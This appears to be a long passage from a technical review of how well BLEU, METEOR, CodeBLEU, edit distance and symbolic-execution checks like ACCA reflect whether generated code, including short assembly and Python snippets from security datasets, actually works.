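BLEU did better in the 2025 results than that advice would suggest. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic scorers with human ratings. Lavie is one of METEOR's two designers, but METEOR was not among the scorers. The figures below, averaged over 14 language pairs, measure how often a scorer agrees with people about which of two systems, or two translations of the same text, is better. The measure for systems also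 accounts for how certain the difference is. These figures aren't comparable with the correlations above.

| Scorer | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, without a reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Control that uses neither source nor reference | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The control is a model that rates a translation from the output alone, so it cannot measure whether the meaning is right. BLEU beat it by 0.198 at ranking translation systems but by only 0.049 on single texts. The large language model was best at ranking systems but slightly worse than the control on single texts.

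Lavie and colleagues were surprised that older text-matching metrics did so well and could not fully explain it. They suggested that harder and longer texts and a wider range of languages may have contributed. They also found that some neural metrics had become less reliable because developers now tune translation systems to score well on them. When they excluded systems that had probably been tuned this way, agreement for COMET-22, a widely used neural metric, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while agreement for BLEU hardly changed.

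BLEU's agreement with human judgments of translation systems was 0.151 lower for language pairs with poor reference translations than for those with good ones. BLEU was also bad at detecting catastrophic translations, defined as those that people rated below 10 out of 100, such as when some systems wrote Serbian in the wrong alphabet. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, a second human annotator scored 86% at detecting the catastrophic Serbian translations, while BLEU scored 18% even with its best cut-off.

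Lavie and colleagues calculated that two systems must differ by 3.0 BLEU points for 80% confidence that human judges would find a significant difference in the same direction. They cautioned against treating this figure as a replacement for human evaluation. Similarly, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) presented the WMT translation contest's automatic ranking as provisional until the more reliable human results were available.

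### The use that held up

BLEU has remained fairly good at the job it was designed for. A developer can run the old and new versions of a translation system on the same test set and learn within minutes whether a change made the translations much worse. Callison-Burch and colleagues criticized BLEU but approved of using it to track broad changes to one system, compare systems of similar design and tune a system's settings. They wrote that many of these tasks would be impossible without a cheap metric. Mathur and colleagues later objected largely because better automatic metrics, such as chrF, had become available.

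A team choosing between two versions of a code generator is in a similar position and may reasonably use BLEU or METEOR for a first look. Whether the scores are as trustworthy for code as for translation depends on whether three assumptions that suit translation also suit code: quality comes in degrees, errors average out over a corpus, and a nearly correct output is still mostly useful.

### Which assumptions hold for a program that must run

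Translation quality comes in degrees, which is why judges can rate it from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. A reader who understands most of a clumsy paragraph has gained something. Programs can also be partly right, for instance by handling ordinary inputs and failing on rare ones. But the line counters with a missing bracket or a wrong file name failed completely. A short command with a single purpose usually either works or doesn't, so the assumption that quality comes in degrees mostly doesn't hold for such commands.

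The assumption that errors average out is only partly right. If two similar models are equally likely to write correct code that differs from the reference, the marks they lose for it may cancel out when a researcher compares their average scores. They will not cancel out if the models write in different styles. Even a fair ranking doesn't show how many outputs work. Suppose one model copies the reference exactly in 50 tasks out of 100 and shares no text with it in the other 50. A second model writes 100 broken scripts, each 50% similar to its reference. Both have an average similarity of 50%, but the first has at least 50 working scripts, if the references work, and the second has none. An average also doesn't show whether a particular script works, and METEOR was a weak measure of single items even in translation.

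Near-misses can lose their value in translation too. To illustrate their task, Lavie and colleagues score "I don't speak Spanish!" at 25% as a translation of the Italian for "We don't speak Italian," although the edit-distance similarity of the two English sentences is 0.65. Still, human readers can often correct a wrong word from its context, whereas PowerShell does not fill in a missing bracket. Of the three assumptions, the one that near-misses have value fails most clearly for code that must run as written.

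A person may be able to repair broken code. A security tester who knows PowerShell could add a missing bracket in seconds, while a novice might not understand the error message. The same near-miss, with the same similarity score, can therefore be very useful to one user and useless to another.

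## Evidence from ordinary code that similar text need not work

Researchers who build tools for everyday programming borrowed BLEU from machine translation, and some later checked whether it suited code. They compared BLEU scores first with human ratings and then with the results of running the code. Ordinary code is easier to run safely than offensive code, so they could test outputs in bulk.

### One developer's verdict on 2,250 translations

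Developers often have to rewrite a program in another language, for instance to turn an Android app into an iPhone app. By 2019, several tools did this automatically, with methods and scores from machine translation. Tran, Tran and colleagues (2019) knew of no study that had tested BLEU on source code, so they carried one out in *Does BLEU Score Work for Code Migration?*

The researchers collected 34,209 methods (named blocks of code that each do one job) that programmers had written in Java and then rewritten by hand in C#. Translation models converted the same Java methods to C#. For each model, a developer with more than eight years' experience in both languages compared 375 outputs with the handwritten C# versions. The top score of 4 meant the output did the same thing as the handwritten version. Lower scores reflected how willing the developer would be to repair the output, down to 0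 for one that was better thrown away.

BLEU's correlation with these scores averaged 0.58 across three models, and an edit-distance similarity that counted tokens instead of characters averaged 0.59. Both correlations are moderate, and the rating scale probably inflated them, because a developer is more willing to repair an output that already looks like the answer. Only one person gave the ratings.

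BLEU can score broken code higher than working code. One model's C# output scored 0.67 even though a misplaced opening brace kept it from compiling. Another output worked but scored only 0.4 because it used a different kind of loop and different spacing from the reference code.

Tran and colleagues also reordered pieces of one model's code so that the average BLEU score stayed the same, adapting the method Callison-Burch and colleagues had used to scramble a sentence without lowering its BLEU score. The developer's average rating of the code fell from 0.88 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A real model is unlikely to fail in this way, but the experiment shows that equal BLEU scores don't guarantee equal quality.

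### From matching text to running tests

The developer needed about 45 hours to rate 2,250 outputs. In *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages*, Lachaux, Roziere and colleagues (2020) used tests instead of a human judge. Their model, TransCoder, translates functions between C++, Java and Python. They took 852 functions from a website of programming exercises, ran each translation on a set of inputs, and counted it as correct if it returned the same output as the reference every time. They called the share of correct translations computational accuracy.

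| Translation | Exact match (%) | BLEU (0–100) | Computational accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java to C++ | 24.7 | 97.0 | 80.9 |
| C++ to Java | 3.1 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
| C++ to Python | 6.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 |
| Java to Python | 3.7 | 68.1 | 35.0 |
| Python to C++ | 4.9 | 65.4 | 32.2 |
| Python to Java | 0.8 | 64.6 | 24.7 |

Of the translations from C++ to Java, 60.9% worked but only 3.1% were identical to the reference, so exact match missed nearly all of the working code.

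Lachaux and colleagues' figures show that the size of a BLEU score is a poor guide to how much of the translated code works. Three quarters of the translations in the set that scored 64.6 failed. BLEU is only 5.5 points lower for Python to Java than for C++ to Python, but accuracy is lower by almost half. The figures don't support the broader conclusion that BLEU correlates poorly with computational accuracy, because BLEU puts the six kinds of translation in exactly the same order as the tests do, and its correlation with accuracy is 0.98. Since all six results come from one model, they can't show whether BLEU would rank rival models correctly.

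In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code from a description, and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. They evaluated the code by running tests, an average of 7.7 per problem. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on much of the public code on GitHub and might have seen the answers to existing problems.

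Their main measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k outputs passes all of a problem's tests. To estimate it, they generated n outputs for each problem, counted the number c that passed, and used this formula:

pass@k = average over all problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k outputs picked at random from the n are all failures. Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, and pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Chen and colleagues showed that it is biased to estimate pass@2 by squaring the failure rate, which here would give 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. They used the full formula with 200 outputs per problem.

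Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one output each and 70.2% with 100, so repeated attempts, which are one form of elicitation, more than doubled the measured capability. But using pass@k assumes that someone can recognise the output that works. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the tests to pick the best of 100 outputs, and 44.5% when they used the model's confidence instead.

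Chen and colleagues also calculated BLEU scores for their largest model's outputs. Programs that failed the tests, and so certainly behaved differently from the reference on some input, "often" scored higher than programs that passed. The researchers plotted the scores for four randomly chosen problems, and in each one the ranges for right and wrong programs overlapped substantially. This shows that BLEU can't reliably separate right programs from wrong ones, but the researchers didn't report how often wrong programs scored higher overall.

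### Two models with the same BLEU score

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev et al., 2022) gives the example of a request to join the strings a, b and c. One model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which scored 48 on BLEU's 100-point scale even though it omits c and doesn't join the strings.

They then imagine two models, each with a BLEU score of 50. One scores 50 on every output, and each output is about as useless as that attempt to join the strings. The other scores 100 on half of its outputs and 0 on the rest. A programmer would much prefer the second model, because the chance that a program works does not rise linearly with its score.

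Evtikhiev and colleagues found a similar tie between real models. Five models wrote short Python answers, mostly one line long, to 472 questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow. Programmers rated each answer from "not at all helpful" to "very helpful" without knowing which model had written it. The table gives all scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers tested three versions of TranX, a smaller model.

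| Model | BLEU | METEOR | Programmers' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.4 | 28.4 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 44.0 | 26.7 |
| TranX with extra training | 31.5 | 46.6 | 35.2 |
| TranX with extra training and reranking | 33.1 | 48.3 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 50.7 | 59.9 |

Codex ties with the best version of TranX on BLEU, but programmers rated Codex almost 20 points higher. METEOR ranks all five models in the same order as the programmers did, though it gives Codex a lead of only 2.4 points. Every version of TranX was trained on this collection of questions and answers, while Codex had only three examples in its prompt. BLEU may therefore have underrated Codex, as it underrated Systran in translation.

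Five models make only ten pairs, so the researchers created artificial models by swapping between 1% and 30% of a model's outputs for better or worse ones. They then counted how often a metric's scores and the programmers' ratings led to different conclusions about whether two models differed significantly, or about which was better. This happened for 18% of pairs with BLEU and 14% with METEOR. On a second dataset, where the task is to write code representing cards from the game *Hearthstone*, the rates were 45% and 42%. The pairs aren't independent, because the artificial models share most of their outputs, and the metrics were compared with ratings of helpfulness rather than test results.

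For the short Python answers, Evtikhiev and colleagues recommended ignoring any gap of less than five points between two models' scores. That threshold is lenient for the older metrics, because even when two models were five to ten points apart, METEOR's results differed from the programmers' judgments on 9% of pairs and BLEU's on 12%.

### Higher scores from copying the reference's style

Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation*, showed how far a score can rise when a model imitates the style of the references. They asked ChatGPT to write Java methods from English descriptions. The references in their dataset had no comments, and every method had already been renamed "function" and its inputs "arg0", "arg1" and so on. They told ChatGPT to follow the same conventions and to be concise. They also used each reference to tell it which existing methods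 to call and whether to include error handling.

The score on CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, rose from 28 to 50. Some of the hints may have helped ChatGPT write better programs, but changing names and leaving out comments doesn't change what a program does.

Three of the researchers then examined 100 outputs and voted on whether each did the same thing as its reference. They repeated this for a second task, translating C# into Java.

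| Task | BLEU | CodeBLEU | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to code | 26.9 | 50.2 | 31 of 100 |
| Code to code | 16.8 | 48.8 | 59 of 100 |

Both metrics were higher for the task on which ChatGPT was right about half as often. BLEU's designers would not have recommended comparing scores across the two tasks, because the references differ, but a reader who sees only the scores might easily do so. The counts of correct answers are also less reliable than test results because they come from votes. Some descriptions were too vague for anyone to work out the reference from them. One mentioned a namespace for "encoding and decoding messages", while the reference only returned a stored value.

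### Attempts to repair the metrics

Several newer metrics still use a reference but are designed to better reflect what the code does. The test for odd numbers, whose reference is `if count % 2 != 0:`, shows what they add. Candidate A, `if count % 2 == 0:`, does the opposite, and candidate B, `if count % 2:`, is correct.

chrF compares runs of one to six characters instead of whole tokens, so a small difference in a name or in spacing costs less than it does on BLEU. With the usual extra weight on recall, A scores 0.69 and B scores 0.66. With equal weight on precision and recall, B rises to 0.73 and overtakes A. chrF is therefore fairer to B than BLEU is, but the order depends on a setting that has nothing to do with odd numbers. In the study by Evtikhiev and colleagues, chrF disagreed with programmers on 8% of pairs for the short Python answers, the lowest rate of the six metrics they tested.

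Nearly all programs in a language share keywords and punctuation, so CrystalBLEU removes the most common runs of tokens before it calculates BLEU. This stops unrelated programs from scoring as similar. But `==` and `!=` are also common, so the filter could discard the token that makes A wrong. Filtering may also leave little of a short program. When Naik applied CrystalBLEU to short Python functions, the median score was zero.

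CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of BLEU, a version of BLEU that gives extra weight to keywords, and two other measures. One is the share of the reference's syntax tree, a diagram of its grammatical structure, that also occurs in the output. The other is the share of matching data flows, which record where each variable gets its value. These two measures help when an output merely renames its variables. They do not detect the fault in A, because its syntax tree has the same shape as the reference's and its `count` comes from the same place. CodeBLEU scores conflicted with programmers' judgments on 17% of pairs for the short Python answers and 63% for the *Hearthstone* cards, so on that evidence CodeBLEU is no better than BLEU.

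Tran and colleagues also proposed RUBY, a metric that compares graphs of how the statements in each program depend on one another. If an output is too broken to produce a graph, RUBY compares syntax trees, and failing that, tokens. Its correlation with the developer's ratings averaged 0.78, against 0.58 for BLEU. Comparing graphs alone gave correlations of 0.82 to 0.93, but for one model the researchers could build graphs for only 75 of 375 outputs. RUBY did worse in the later study, where it disagreed with programmers on 19% of pairs for the short Python answers.

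Embedding-based scores use a neural network to represent each token as a list of numbers based on its context, so tokens used in similar ways get similar numbers. CodeBERTScore matches each token in one program with the most similar token in the other and averages the similarities. It can therefore count a synonym that BLEU would miss.

Naik tested whether it also measures function, with ten models and 421 Python problems that come with tests. CodeBERTScore's correlation with passing the tests was only 0.16. Plain edit-distance similarity did slightly better, at 0.19. The two scores ranked outputs in much the same order, so CodeBERTScore seems to be mostly a more elaborate measure of similar text. These are some of the results on MBPP, the larger of the two problem sets:

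| Model | Problems solved | Edit-distance similarity | BLEU | CodeBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 0.458 | 0.301 | 0.862 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 62% | 0.474 | 0.317 | 0.857 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 49% | 0.229 | 0.085 | 0.749 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 1% | 0.237 | 0.036 | 0.752 |

CodeGemma solved about half of the problems and WizardCoder almost none, but WizardCoder scored slightly higher on both edit-distance similarity and CodeBERTScore. At the top of the table, CodeQwen scored better than GPT-4 on both edit distance and BLEU, although GPT-4 solved many more problems. In translation, overlap metrics worked best when averaged over a whole system's outputs, so these reversals count against them more than errors on single outputs would.

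Other researchers have moved away from comparing text. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) describes CodeScore, a model that learns from test results to predict what share of the tests a program would pass, and ICE-Score, which asks a large language model to grade the code without a reference. Both estimate whether a program works without running it. According to *CODE-DITING* (2025), metrics that compare code with a reference penalise correct programs that take a different approach, even when the metrics use syntax or data flow.

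### What programmers value in code that fails

The best case for similarity scores comes from a study of what programmers find useful. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) showed 49 professional programmers outputs from five models for HumanEval problems and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how useful each output would be as a starting point.

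Programmers rated all but 2 of the 77 outputs that passed the tests at least "somewhat useful". But they gave the same rating or higher to 90 of the 213 outputs that failed, or 42%. One failing output, which counts the even and odd digits of a number, had an edit-distance similarity of 0.93 to the reference and needed only a small addition to handle negative numbers.

Dibia and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of evidence:

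combined score = the smaller of 1 and (test result + edit-distance similarity)

The test result is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A program that passes scores 1 however unusual its wording, while one that fails gets partial credit for resembling the reference. Candidate B therefore scores 1 and candidate A scores 0.94. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the programmers' ratings, about 14% higher than the 0.61 for the test result alone. The correlation was 0.48 for edit-distance similarity alone and 0.36 for BLEU.

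Similarity carries information that a pass-or-fail test misses. Evtikhiev and colleagues argue that when two models both fail every test, one may still be much closer to a solution. Dibia and colleagues add that programmers tend to write in conventional ways, so a correct answer often looks like the reference. They suggest edit-distance similarity as a reasonable substitute when running the code is too costly or dangerous.

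However, the programmers were rating how much the code would help them, not whether it would work without changes. Their usefulness ratings correlated at 0.94 with how little effort they thought a repair would take, and they were professionals who could see the tests and a correct solution. Despite its 93% similarity, the program that mishandles negative numbers still fails on some inputs unless someone repairs it. A coding agent can run its own code and correct errors, so it may also turn a near-miss into a working program, but evaluators can measure that by testing the final program.

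The sample may also exaggerate how often failing code is useful, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which tests and similarity disagreed. This gave extra weight to failing code that closely resembled the reference. Similarity correlated only weakly with passing the tests (0.33), although the choice of problems would have lowered that figure.

### Newer models and harder tests

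In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 randomly generated programs to examine whether code with similar text behaves the same way. Each program calculates a checksum, a number that depends on the program's intermediate results and will almost certainly change if a step goes wrong. The researchers compiled the programs into assembly, a readable form of machine instructions. They then used Meta's LLM Compiler model to translate the assembly into a higher-level language and compiled the result again. A translation counted as correct if the final program produced the original checksum.

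For every translation that compiled, they compared the original assembly with the new assembly. They did this for programs compiled with and without optimisation, which rearranges code to make it run faster.

| Programs | Metric | Average, correct | Average, incorrect | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | BLEU-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Unoptimised | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
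| Optimised | BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Optimised | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The scores of correct and incorrect translations overlapped heavily. Many programs scoring above 0.9 failed, and many scoring below 0.7 worked. For unoptimised programs, BLEU-4 did not help distinguish correct translations from incorrect ones. CodeBLEU helped somewhat for optimised programs, but a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation. The study covers one model, and its random programs look unlike anything a person would write, so its exact figures may not carry over to other code.

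*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) found that CodeBLEU did not reliably reflect whether concurrent programs were correct. These programs run several threads at once, and a mistake may appear only when the threads' steps happen in a particular order. The study gave 23 models 115 such problems in Java and checked the resulting programs with a tool that systematically tries the possible orders, within set limits. Ordinary tests try only a few of those orders, so they might have missed some of the mistakes.

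Similarity scores remain common for code completion, where a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it. *Green AI* (2026) cites a literature review that lists edit-distance similarity, exact match and BLEU among the most common metrics for that task. It argues that similar but incorrect code can still save a developer work, and it reports pass@1 where tests are available. *DevBench* (2026) reports similarity alongside test results and grades from a language model.

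Researchers who recover source code from compiled programs, which is useful for analysing malware, have more measures to choose from. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 53 metrics in recent papers. They tested leading methods on 45,000 samples and scored textual similarity separately from functional similarity. Agent4Decompile was best at producing code that compiled and behaved like the original, while the main advantages of SK2Decompile and FidelityGPT were readability and textual similarity.

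## Evidence from offensive assembly and Python snippets

Offensive code often differs from ordinary code in that many snippets are only a line or two long and much of the code just moves single bytes between memory and the processor. Liguori and colleagues believed their study was the first to check automatic scores on code for security uses. They scored two models' outputs with 23 metrics, then read every output to judge whether it was correct.

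### Scores for correct and wrong outputs

The study used two collections of code from public exploits, with an English description for each snippet. One has 3,715 assembly snippets, mostly from shellcode, the short programs that an attack loads into a vulnerable application. The other has 15,540 Python snippets from programs that disguise shellcode to get it past antivirus software. The assembly snippets average 4.75 tokens and the Python ones 11.9. Liguori and colleagues set aside a tenth of each collection for testing.

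They trained Seq2Seq, an older kind of translation network that learned only from these pairs, and CodeBERT, which had already trained on millions of lines of code in six programming languages. The 23 metrics are of only six kinds. Fifteen are versions of ROUGE, four are versions of BLEU, and the others are METEOR, edit-distance similarity, exact match and a check on whether the code compiles.

Several of the researchers independently compared each output with its description, without using the reference, and discussed disagreements until they reached a verdict. They judged 53% of the assembly outputs and 59% of the Python outputs correct. These are the average scores:

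| Metric | Assembly, correct | Assembly, wrong | Python, correct | Python, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| METEOR | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Exact match | 0.79 | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Compiles | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

Correct outputs scored higher on every metric, so the scores carry some information about correctness, but wrong outputs also scored well. If these averages held for other models, a model that got every Python task wrong would still score 0.66 on edit distance, compared with 0.91 for one that got every task right. In both languages, wrong outputs averaged above 0.50 on edit distance and 0.40 on METEOR, the levels Bessa and colleagues reported exceeding with RedShell, although scores for PowerShell may not be comparable.

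Exact match has the opposite weakness. It rejected every wrong output, but also many correct ones. Only 41% of all assembly outputs and 27% of all Python outputs were identical to their references. Among the correct outputs, 21% in assembly and 57% in Python differed from the reference.

### Two examples with registers

Liguori and colleagues illustrate both kinds of error with assembly instructions that contain no attack. The instructions use registers, which are small named storage slots in the processor, such as EAX, EBX and EDX. DL is the lowest byte of EDX, and BL is the lowest byte of EBX.

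| Task | Reference | Output | Edit-distance similarity | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy EAX into EDX | `mov EDX, EAX` | `push EAX`, then `pop EDX` | 0.31 | Yes |
| Clear EDX and put 5 in its lowest byte | `xor EDX, EDX`, then `mov DL, 5` | `xor EDX, EDX`, then `mov BL, 5` | 0.96 | No |

The reference copies EAX into EDX with a single instruction. The output puts the value on the stack, an area of memory for temporary values, then takes it off into EDX. EDX ends up with the same value either way, but the output scores only 0.31 on edit distance, 0.24 on METEOR and 0.11 on BLEU-4.

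In the other task, `xor EDX, EDX` sets EDX to zero, and the next instruction should put 5 in EDX's lowest byte. The output has one wrong letter in 25 characters, so its edit-distance similarity is 1 − 1/25 = 0.96. The error leaves EDX at zero and overwrites part of EBX, which a later instruction may need.

Some assembly instructions also have two names. For example, `je` and `jz` both jump to another part of the program if the last result was zero, while `jne` jumps if it was not. If the reference is `je label`, the equivalent `jz label` scores 0.88 on edit distance and the opposite instruction, `jne label`, scores 0.89.

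### Why scores ran high for assembly and low for Python

The median of the 23 metrics was 60% for assembly, 7 points above the share of correct outputs. For Python, it was 45%, 14 points below that share. Liguori and colleagues attribute the difference to the languages. Assembly has a small set of instructions in a fixed format, so even instructions with different effects look alike. Python has more ways to write the same thing, so a correct output is more likely to differ from its reference.

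However, the median mostly reflects the many versions of ROUGE and BLEU. Edit-distance similarity averaged 0.79 for assembly and 0.81 for Python, and METEOR averaged 0.72 and 0.74. Both metrics were well above the share of correct outputs in both languages. Reading the METEOR score of 0.74 as the share of Python snippets that worked would overstate that share by 15 percentage points.

Some metrics averaged very close to the share of outputs that humans judged correct. For Python, BLEU-1, which counts only single matching tokens, averaged 0.58, and 59% of outputs were correct. The match is a coincidence. BLEU-1 averaged 0.69 on correct outputs, which is too low, and 0.44 on incorrect ones, which is too high, and at this mix of outputs the errors cancelled out. If those two averages stayed the same, a model with 90% of its outputs correct would score about 0.67, and one with 20% correct would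 score about 0.49.

### How well the scores sort single outputs

Liguori and colleagues also calculated the correlation between each output's score and the human verdict on it:

| Metric | Assembly, Seq2Seq | Assembly, CodeBERT | Python, Seq2Seq | Python, CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| METEOR | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
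| BLEU-1 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Exact match correlated best with the verdicts for assembly, and edit distance did for Python, but edit distance's correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the Python verdicts. METEOR's correlation for Python was 0.38 with one model and 0.55 with the other, so a metric that works acceptably for one model may not work for another.

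BLEU-4 performs poorly partly because many snippets are too short to contain a run of four tokens. Liguori and colleagues show that ROUGE-4, which also counts runs of four, gives a score of zero to a perfect copy of the two-token instruction `jmp decode`.

BLEU-4's low correlations seem inconsistent with its averages for assembly, which were 0.81 for correct outputs and 0.39 for wrong ones. For scores between 0 and 1, a gap this wide implies a correlation of at least 0.4. Liguori and colleagues probably pooled the counts across outputs to get the averages but scored each output separately to get the correlations. BLEU-4 can therefore look useful when averaged but be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular snippet is correct.

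### What the researchers recommend

Liguori and colleagues favour exact match for languages with a fixed structure, such as assembly, and edit distance for more varied code, such as Python. They also suggest exact match for tasks so hard that models mostly fail, and checking whether the code compiles for tasks that models nearly always get right.

The advice about difficulty is awkward to apply, because evaluators would need to know roughly how often a model is right before choosing a metric. If the model turned out to be weak, a compile check would be very misleading, since 72% of the wrong assembly outputs and 79% of the wrong Python outputs compiled.

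Their case for edit distance in Python is also open to question. Offensive Python contains many hexadecimal (base-16) numbers. If one digit is wrong, ROUGE counts the whole token as a mismatch, while edit distance lowers the score only slightly. They count this tolerance in favour of edit distance, and it did help the correlation. But if the wrong digit changes a value the program needs, ROUGE's harsher score is the right one.

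They found no metric that suits every language and task, and concluded that "using a simple metric (however smart) is often not sufficient". They didn't claim that their recommended metrics are enough to determine whether code is correct, and they called for automatic methods that analyse what the code does.

### Comparing effects instead of text

Cotroneo and colleagues, an overlapping team, built such a method for assembly, called Assembly Code Correctness Assessment (ACCA). It uses symbolic execution, which works through a program with symbols in place of input values. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that doubles a number x and behaves differently if the result is 12. Ordinary testing would have to try the right number to trigger that behavior. Symbolic execution records the condition 2x = 12, and a program called a solver finds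 that x must be 6.

ACCA first accepts any output that is identical to the reference. Otherwise it tries to assemble the output into machine code, and rejects it if that fails. If it assembles, ACCA executes the output and the reference symbolically from the same starting state and compares the final states for every path through the code. A state includes the registers, the values on the stack, and the flags, which are single bits that record facts about recent results, such as whether a result was zero.

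The register examples show why this works better than comparing text. If a, b and d stand for whatever EAX, EBX and EDX contain at the start, the code changes them as follows:

| Code | EAX at the end | EBX at the end | EDX at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mov EDX, EAX` | a | b | a |
| `push EAX`, then `pop EDX` | a | b | a |
| `xor EDX, EDX`, then `mov DL, 5` | a | b | 5 |
| `xor EDX, EDX`, then `mov BL, 5` | a | b, with its lowest byte changed to 5 | 0 |

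The two ways of copying EAX leave the same values in all three registers. The snippets that differ by one letter leave different values in EBX and EDX. Because a, b and d can be any starting values, the comparison covers every case, not just a few tests.

Cotroneo and colleagues tested ACCA on 590 tasks with each of five models, which gave 2,950 outputs. Three people with assembly expertise judged every output. The table gives each method's correlation with their verdicts. The methods include ChatGPT 3.5, which judged the code once with the reference for comparison and once with only the description.

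| Method | Average | Lowest for any model | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCA | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, with the reference | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Exact match | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Compiles | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT 3.5, with the description | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.44 |

ACCA had the highest correlation for every model. BLEU-4's correlation was much higher than the figure of about 0.22 that Liguori and colleagues found for assembly, although both teams used the same NLTK module. Longer snippets or a different smoothing setting could explain the difference.

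ACCA agreed with the human verdict on about 93% of outputs. Nearly half of the outputs were exact copies of the reference, which ACCA accepts automatically, so part of this agreement was easy to reach. If the human reviewers also accepted all of those copies, agreement on the remaining outputs was about 87%. ACCA took around 0.2 seconds per snippet, compared with about 20 seconds for a person.

### Why ACCA rejects some correct answers

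Human reviewers accepted 71% of the outputs on average, ACCA accepted 65%, and about 47% matched the reference exactly. ACCA therefore accepted roughly three quarters of the correct outputs that exact match missed. When ACCA disagreed with the human reviewers, about 99% of the time it rejected an output they had accepted.

Most of these rejections come from relying on a single reference. For instance, one task was to put the contents of EAX into the register ESI. The reference copied the value with `mov esi, eax`, and a model wrote `xchg esi, eax`, which swaps the two registers. ESI gets the right value either way, but the swap also changes EAX, so the final states differ. Another task was to put a zero on the stack. The reference cleared EDX to get the zero, and the model cleared EAX. The description allows either register, but ACCA accepts only code that leaves the same state as the reference.

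ACCA's strictness is sometimes justified. If a later instruction uses the old value of EAX, swapping the registers will break the program. Human reviewers can also miss side effects. `ADD EAX, 1` and `INC EAX` both add one to EAX, but only `ADD` changes the carry flag, which records whether an addition overflowed. A program that checks this flag afterwards could behave differently depending on which instruction was used.

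The method would also be much harder to use on a long script that contacts other machines than on a short assembly snippet. Bailey and Nicholas explain that each branch in a program can double the number of paths to follow, and that a loop may create an unlimited number. If the code uses files or a network, the analysis also needs a model of how those systems respond. Cotroneo and colleagues stop ACCA after 100 steps and count any unfinished output as wrong. This affected only 16 of the 2,950 outputs, because assembly snippets are so short.

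### The 2026 follow-up

*Reading between the Lines* (Improta, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with nine models and 2,167 pairs of assembly code and descriptions. It kept exact match, edit distance, METEOR and ROUGE-L, and added CrystalBLEU, the filtered version of BLEU. It also added ACCA, which an earlier version of the study did not use.

They considered pass@k, the test-based measure from the Codex study, but decided against it because reliable tests are hard to write for shellcode, which depends on the processor type, register contents and each instruction's side effects. They add that a working result, such as a command shell opening, isn't enough to show that every instruction is correct. This matters to a researcher checking whether a model translated each line properly, while someone who only wants the program to work would care more about the result.

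In one part of the study, models had to write code from descriptions that left out some details. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages:

| Model | Edit-distance similarity | METEOR | Exact match | Correct according to ACCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 81.7 | 74.9 | 59.4 | 59.4 |
| CodeBERT | 77.3 | 67.4 | 46.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 68.3 | 58.5 | 32.1 | 32.4 |
| CodeGen | 61.0 | 52.7 | 30.9 | 31.0 |
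| CodeGPT | 47.0 | 38.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| StableCode | 40.4 | 36.8 | 10.9 | 12.8 |

Edit distance and METEOR rank these models in the same order as ACCA, so either metric would have been enough to choose the best one. The size of a score can still be misleading. CodeGen scored 52.7 on METEOR, but only 31% of its outputs were correct.

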